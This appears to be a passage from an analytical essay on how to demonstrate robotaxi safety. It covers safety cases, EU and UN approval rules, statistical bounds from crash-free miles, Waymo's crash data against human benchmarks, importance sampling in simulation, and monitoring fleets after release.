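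A numerical target wouldn't be enough, because the developer would also have to show that the car met it. Burton and McDermid mention a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one in 10 million hours, but warn that such targets are hard to demonstrate with enough confidence. Driving conditions also vary so much that results from one set may not apply to another. Burton and McDermid therefore want separate criteria for different scenarios, and indicators that the operator can measure after launch.

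A British proposal would have a regulator check such a target against data from the road. The regulator would work with the manufacturer if only one manufacturer's cars exceeded the target, but might conclude that the specifications and regulations were at fault if every manufacturer's cars did. This check makes the target more useful, though the public bears the risk while the data accumulate.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

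UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one directly. The standard also lists hazards and questions that engineers might have overlooked.

This format suits the numbered arguments above because it makes their premises explicit. For example, a company might support the claim that its cars are safe on freeways by claiming that they recognise closed lanes and that they stay out of them. Each of these two supporting claims needs its own evidence. A test of whether the cars recognise traffic cones would support the first but not the second.

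*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains how companies can keep checking these claims after launch. They can attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. This is a measurement that shows when the claim may be false. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, may give an earlier warning. For the freeway claim, a lagging indicator could count the cars that enter closed lanes, with a limit of zero. If any car enters one, the company has to investigate and may have to ground the fleet during the investigation.

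Wagner and Carlan concede that confidence in the indicators is low at launch because there is too little data. Their firm, Edge Case Research, advises developers and has helped write standards such as UL 4600, so it has an interest in the method's success. An indicator also has to correspond to a claim that somebody thought to make. If no claim mentions red X signs, a developer may not count how often its cars ignore them.

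### What European and UN rules require

The European Union's regulation 2022/1426 sets conditions for approving a type of fully automated vehicle. As Burton and McDermid described it in early 2023, a manufacturer must pass tests based on a fixed set of scenarios. The authorities also assess the safety concept and the credibility of the simulation tools, and the manufacturer must report on the cars in service.

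Testing every manufacturer's vehicles on the same fixed set of test scenarios makes results easier to compare. But manufacturers can prepare for those scenarios, and passing them gives little information about the ones regulators left out. The assessment of the safety concept and reports from vehicles in service have to cover the rest.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must demonstrate this with simulations, track tests and road trials, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also needs an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life, and must monitor and report on the cars' performance after launch. The last two requirements are close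 to what Gansch and Adee recommend, since they apply to the organisation as well as the car.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM had reported that their entry into force would take only about a month.

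### The gap between what people want and what they specify

A car can pass every test of its specification and still do something nobody wanted. Burton and McDermid call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. They define it as arising when people's unstated and ambiguous intentions are "more diverse than the system's explicit and concrete specification". Like Ashby's law, this definition compares varieties, though they don't present it as an application of the law.

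During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars waited for remote agents, as they were designed to, even where they blocked emergency vehicles. They would have passed a test that checked only whether they waited for an answer.

The semantic gap between a system's intended and specified behaviour undermines coverage arguments in particular, because testers usually take both the scenarios and the correct responses from the specification. If the specification gives the wrong response, testing more combinations won't correct it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that some of what is missing from the specification depends on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody can fully specify.

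Supporters of learned controllers could reply that a network trained on human driving doesn't need a complete specification, because it can learn expectations that nobody has written down, such as leaving room for a nervous cyclist. But human drivers also do things that people don't want from a robotaxi, such as the rolling stops that Tesla reportedly had to remove. Learning from people may therefore meet some expectations that a specification misses, while adding behaviour that the developers never intended.

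Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to systems that use machine learning for specific tasks. They exclude end-to-end learning because they think it raises many questions that need more research and public debate. They recommend that the systems they do consider be resilient as well as robust. A robust car copes with events that its designers foresaw, and a resilient one also copes with events they did not foresee.

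One way to build resilience is to add software that monitors the car and its surroundings and changes the car's behaviour when the risk rises. The main difficulty, which Burton and McDermid acknowledge, is that this software has to recognise hazards that the rest of the car has missed. A simple rule, such as slowing down whenever the sensors disagree, may still help in situations that nobody foresaw.

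### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process in which engineers write requirements, build the system and test it against them. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in response that machine learning isn't the only cause of the difficulty, much of which comes from the open road and would affect any kind of controller.

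In one example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time. The specification is incomplete because it omits hidden areas that may contain people. Engineers can discover this before they decide whether to use rules or a neural network. They then have to include hidden areas in the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them.

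The next step depends on the technology. With a rule-based planner, engineers might add a rule that lowers the speed beside parked vehicles. With a learned planner, they might need to collect training data in which hidden areas are labelled, and then test whether the network has learned to slow down. Nolte and colleagues identify further problems specific to machine learning, such as the difficulty of explaining a network's output and the way small changes in input can cause large changes in output.

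Rule-based and learned controllers can share these problems, because a car with a rule-based planner usually relies on trained perception. Rueß and Burton make the same distinction as Nolte and colleagues, but stress that the two sources of difficulty interact. If a network's outputs are very uncertain, the rest of the system has to allow for that, for example by keeping the car farther from anything that might be a pedestrian.

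Neither paper measures how much of the risk comes from each source. A developer could investigate this by rerunning its failures in simulation with perfect perception. Failures that disappeared would point to perception, and therefore often to a trained network, while the rest would point to planning or the specification. Engineers could distinguish planning failures from specification failures by checking whether the car had done what the specification required. If it had, replacing the network with written rules that met the same specification wouldn't prevent the failure.

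## What can crash-free miles and simulated tests prove?

Crash-free miles put an upper limit on a fleet's crash rate, and the limit falls as the miles accumulate. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have many fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Simulated tests can measure rare crashes much faster, but only the kinds of crash the simulator can produce.

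### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λN). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05

λN = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/N

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

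A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, its death rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the human rate.

Each death raises the limit and therefore the distance needed:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 per 100 million |
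|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 711 million |

Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution for that figure. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion, because the Gaussian approximation works fairly well with 96 deaths.

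### Why a software update weakens old evidence

The bound assumes that the death rate λ stays constant, but a software update can change it. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. If a new planner drove at that pace for eight weeks without a death, its own 32 million miles would support an upper limit on its death rate of 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate.

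Engineers can apply some of the evidence from an earlier version to a new one by showing that the new version does at least as well in recorded and simulated situations. This argument covers only the situations they rerun. For example, the miles that Waymo's cars drove before the 2025 school bus fault provided no evidence about that fault.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It says that separating them would reduce statistical power, and that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool data from several manufacturers. Recent versions account for much of the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove more than a third of its 271.3 million miles in the following six months. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how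 many crashes the fleet has avoided so far, but less useful for predicting how safe the next release will be.

The assumption of independence can also fail. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. A fleet could therefore go 200 million miles without a death and then have several in one week, which would be practically impossible under the constant-rate model.

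### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's latest data release covers driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
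| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Injury crashes are more common, about 183 against an expected 1,024, so the same calculation gives a narrower interval of 79% to 85%.

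A reported reduction in crashes is stronger evidence when more crashes were expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and the Atlanta area. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would still record zero about 15% of the time.

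The results have stayed fairly stable as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later one, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In its release for March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million miles.

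The size of the reduction varies by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. This category includes crashes in which another driver rear-ends a Waymo car.

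### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers calculate a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a San Francisco fleet that moved into denser areas after its commercial launch. The human crash rate in those areas was more than 30% above the county average.

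The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo's figures do. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, this rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the result. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

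The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is appropriate for estimating the effect of replacing average driving, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo says no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, does account for the age of the cars. It reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

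### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison using the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA. Its researchers judged which crashes would normally have led to a police report. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, assuming the benchmark and the researchers' judgements are right.

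The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low San Francisco figure. If police in one city record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had data on only about 555,000 miles there. At the four-city average, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin result is very weak evidence.

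Only Waymo has published enough mileage for this comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares what types of crashes happen rather than how often they happen. Compared with crashes involving human drivers, a smaller share of driverless crashes involve a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. The study includes every operator that files federal reports, though Waymo accounts for 79% of its driverless crashes.

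Jang also compares how often automated vehicles strike the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle strikes them from behind. The ratio is 1 for human drivers and 0.12 for automated vehicles. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower. Those figures imply a ratio of 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's 0.12 despite the different method.

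Driverless cars often have no one inside to be injured, which complicates any comparison of injuries with human-driven cars. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's full data set involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. This answers the objection well for the overall crash rate, but some of the fall in injuries must still come from having fewer people in the cars.

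### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but reaching that distance wouldn't by itself show that its fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. The 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths, the system stays unchanged and the benchmark covers the same kind of streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category without reporting them separately.

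Scanlon and colleagues give the US rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average driving over Waymo's distance would lead to about three deaths, so even one or two deaths in crashes involving its cars would leave the comparison inconclusive. Koopman and Widen question how accurately data on less severe crashes, such as those causing injuries, can predict deaths. A new kind of failure might cause few minor injuries and several deaths.

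### A good average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet's overall rate is a weighted sum. If the fleet meets situation i at a frequency of fᵢ per million miles and causes an injury in a share rᵢ of those meetings, then:

injuries per million miles = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

Suppose a fleet meets 100 stopped school buses per million miles and illegally passes one of them. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, this failure adds 0.001 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet could be ten times worse than human drivers in this situation, and its overall rate would still be about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with or without the failure. In 271 million miles, the fleet would illegally pass about 271 buses, probably without injuring a child. A count of illegal passes would therefore reveal the problem, even though the overall crash rate and the number of injured children would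 not.

Waymo's data release also leaves out some of the driving and harm behind its recent problems. The comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction doesn't show how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, the problem that led California to bar them from freeways. The crash data omits cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

### Should the average decide?

Koopman and Widen argue that automated vehicles must lower net risk, meaning they must cause less total harm than human drivers would, but that this is not enough. In one hypothetical example, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death involves a vehicle that rolled through a stop sign. Koopman and Widen think the public would reject both outcomes, because the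 first shifts risk onto a vulnerable group and the second involves behaviour that would be negligent in a human driver. They also expect people to object to any recognisable pattern of harm that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost.

Supporters of faster deployment reply that waiting also kills people. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, note that about 108 people a day died on American roads in 2024. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled early and late deployment under several assumptions. The study found that releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be "flawless while quietly accepting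 a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands.

Airbags illustrate the argument for looking at net harm. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Rejecting airbags because of those deaths would have led to far more. But engineers also used the pattern in the deaths to improve the design. They found that early airbags endangered certain occupants, such as people sitting out of position, and redesigned them.

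The same is possible for robotaxis, because an operator can restrict one kind of driving while the rest of the service continues. If Waymo's figures are right, such restrictions can lead to more injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week, the difference between 3.77 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes to about 12 crashes a week. If average drivers covered a tenth of those miles instead, there would be about one more injury crash a week. Regulators should weigh those extra crashes against the danger they want to remove. The average crash rate doesn't show how large that danger is for a stopped school bus or a road crew, so Koopman and Widen are right to ask for separate evidence.

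### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

Simulation can reduce the number of miles needed by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting the results for the change, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 simulated runs when traffic behaves naturally. The controller crashes in 1% of the runs with a dangerous cut-in and never in the others, so the crash probability is one in a million per run. Estimating that probability to within about 10% requires about 100 crashes, which would take about 100 million runs.

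An engineer instead makes the cut-in happen in half of all runs. Out of 20,000 runs, 10,000 now contain a cut-in and about 100 end in a crash. The cut-in has a natural probability p of 0.0001 and a simulated probability q of 0.5, so the engineer multiplies each crash by p/q:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

estimated crash probability = 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

This method gives the same answer, with about the same precision, from 1/5,000 as many runs. In general, each crash gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where x is everything that happened in the run. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every x that can occur in traffic and cause a crash.

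Choosing q is much harder in real traffic. A dangerous encounter may depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds, and nothing critical happens in nearly all of those moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select when the surrounding vehicles make a hostile manoeuvre and which one they make. They removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from the latter. The surrounding vehicles otherwise behaved as in recorded traffic, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for the added hostile manoeuvres.

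The team then drove a real automated vehicle among simulated vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. They report that this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. That would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. Those miles would prove the same thing about deaths only if the simulated traffic caused fatal crashes as often and in the same ways as real traffic. Cameras and lidar also can't detect simulated cars, so these tests reveal more about the vehicle's decisions than about its perception.

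### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling can only raise the frequency of situations the simulator can already produce. Suppose the controller in the example also crashes whenever a dog's leash stretches across its path, which happens once in a million natural runs. The true crash probability is then two in a million. If the simulator has no leashes, q is zero for this situation, so the estimate stays at one in a million, and adding more runs only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

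The estimate also depends on natural frequencies taken from recordings. If drivers really cut in three times as often as they do in the recordings, the estimate is a third of what it should be. For a situation that appears once or never in the recordings, the engineer has to guess its natural frequency.

Simulated vehicles can still produce encounters that nobody scripted, but only by combining elements already in the simulator in new ways. Someone has to add any new element, either by imagining it or by taking it from a recording of real driving.

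Reconstructing real crashes provides some of this outside information. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started each one, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people cause now. But crashes involving human drivers don't include the kinds that only a robotaxi would cause, such as one where it drags a person while trying to pull over.

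### Monitoring after release

Because neither miles nor simulations can rule out an unknown fault, the operator has to notice it quickly on the road. How soon it can do so depends on what it counts. Suppose an update doubles every kind of dangerous event in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The first two rows use Waymo's rates, and the third assumes one near miss per 10,000 miles:

| Event | Per week before the update | Per week after it |
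|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crash | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Injury crash | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Near miss | 400 | 800 |

An operator would need years to detect the change from serious injuries and several weeks to detect it from injury crashes. It could detect the change from near misses within a day, because it would count about 114 instead of the usual 57. It could limit the harm further by installing the update on a tenth of its cars and comparing them with its other cars on the same streets.

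Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on automated driving for decades, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that companies should have to report near misses, violent manoeuvres and human takeovers as well as crashes. American federal rules don't require them to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues note that nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone, and that only Waymo had released both its crash and mileage data in a usable form. If another operator reports more crashes, outsiders can't tell whether its system has got worse or its fleet has grown.

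A near miss is a useful warning only if it predicts harm. Hard braking, for example, may mean that a car recognised a danger late, or that it responded well to someone else's mistake. A total count of near misses can also hide a failure in one kind of situation, just as the injury rate can. Operators therefore need to count failures per encounter with a given situation, such as illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses.

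One or two failures can be enough to cast doubt on a safety claim. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass no more than 1 in 100,000 stopped buses. To support the claim with 95% confidence, it would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. If the claim is true, the chance of even one illegal pass in the first 1,000 encounters is only about 1%, and the chance of two is about 1 in 20,000. The company should therefore investigate the first illegal pass immediately, even if its overall crash rate is falling.
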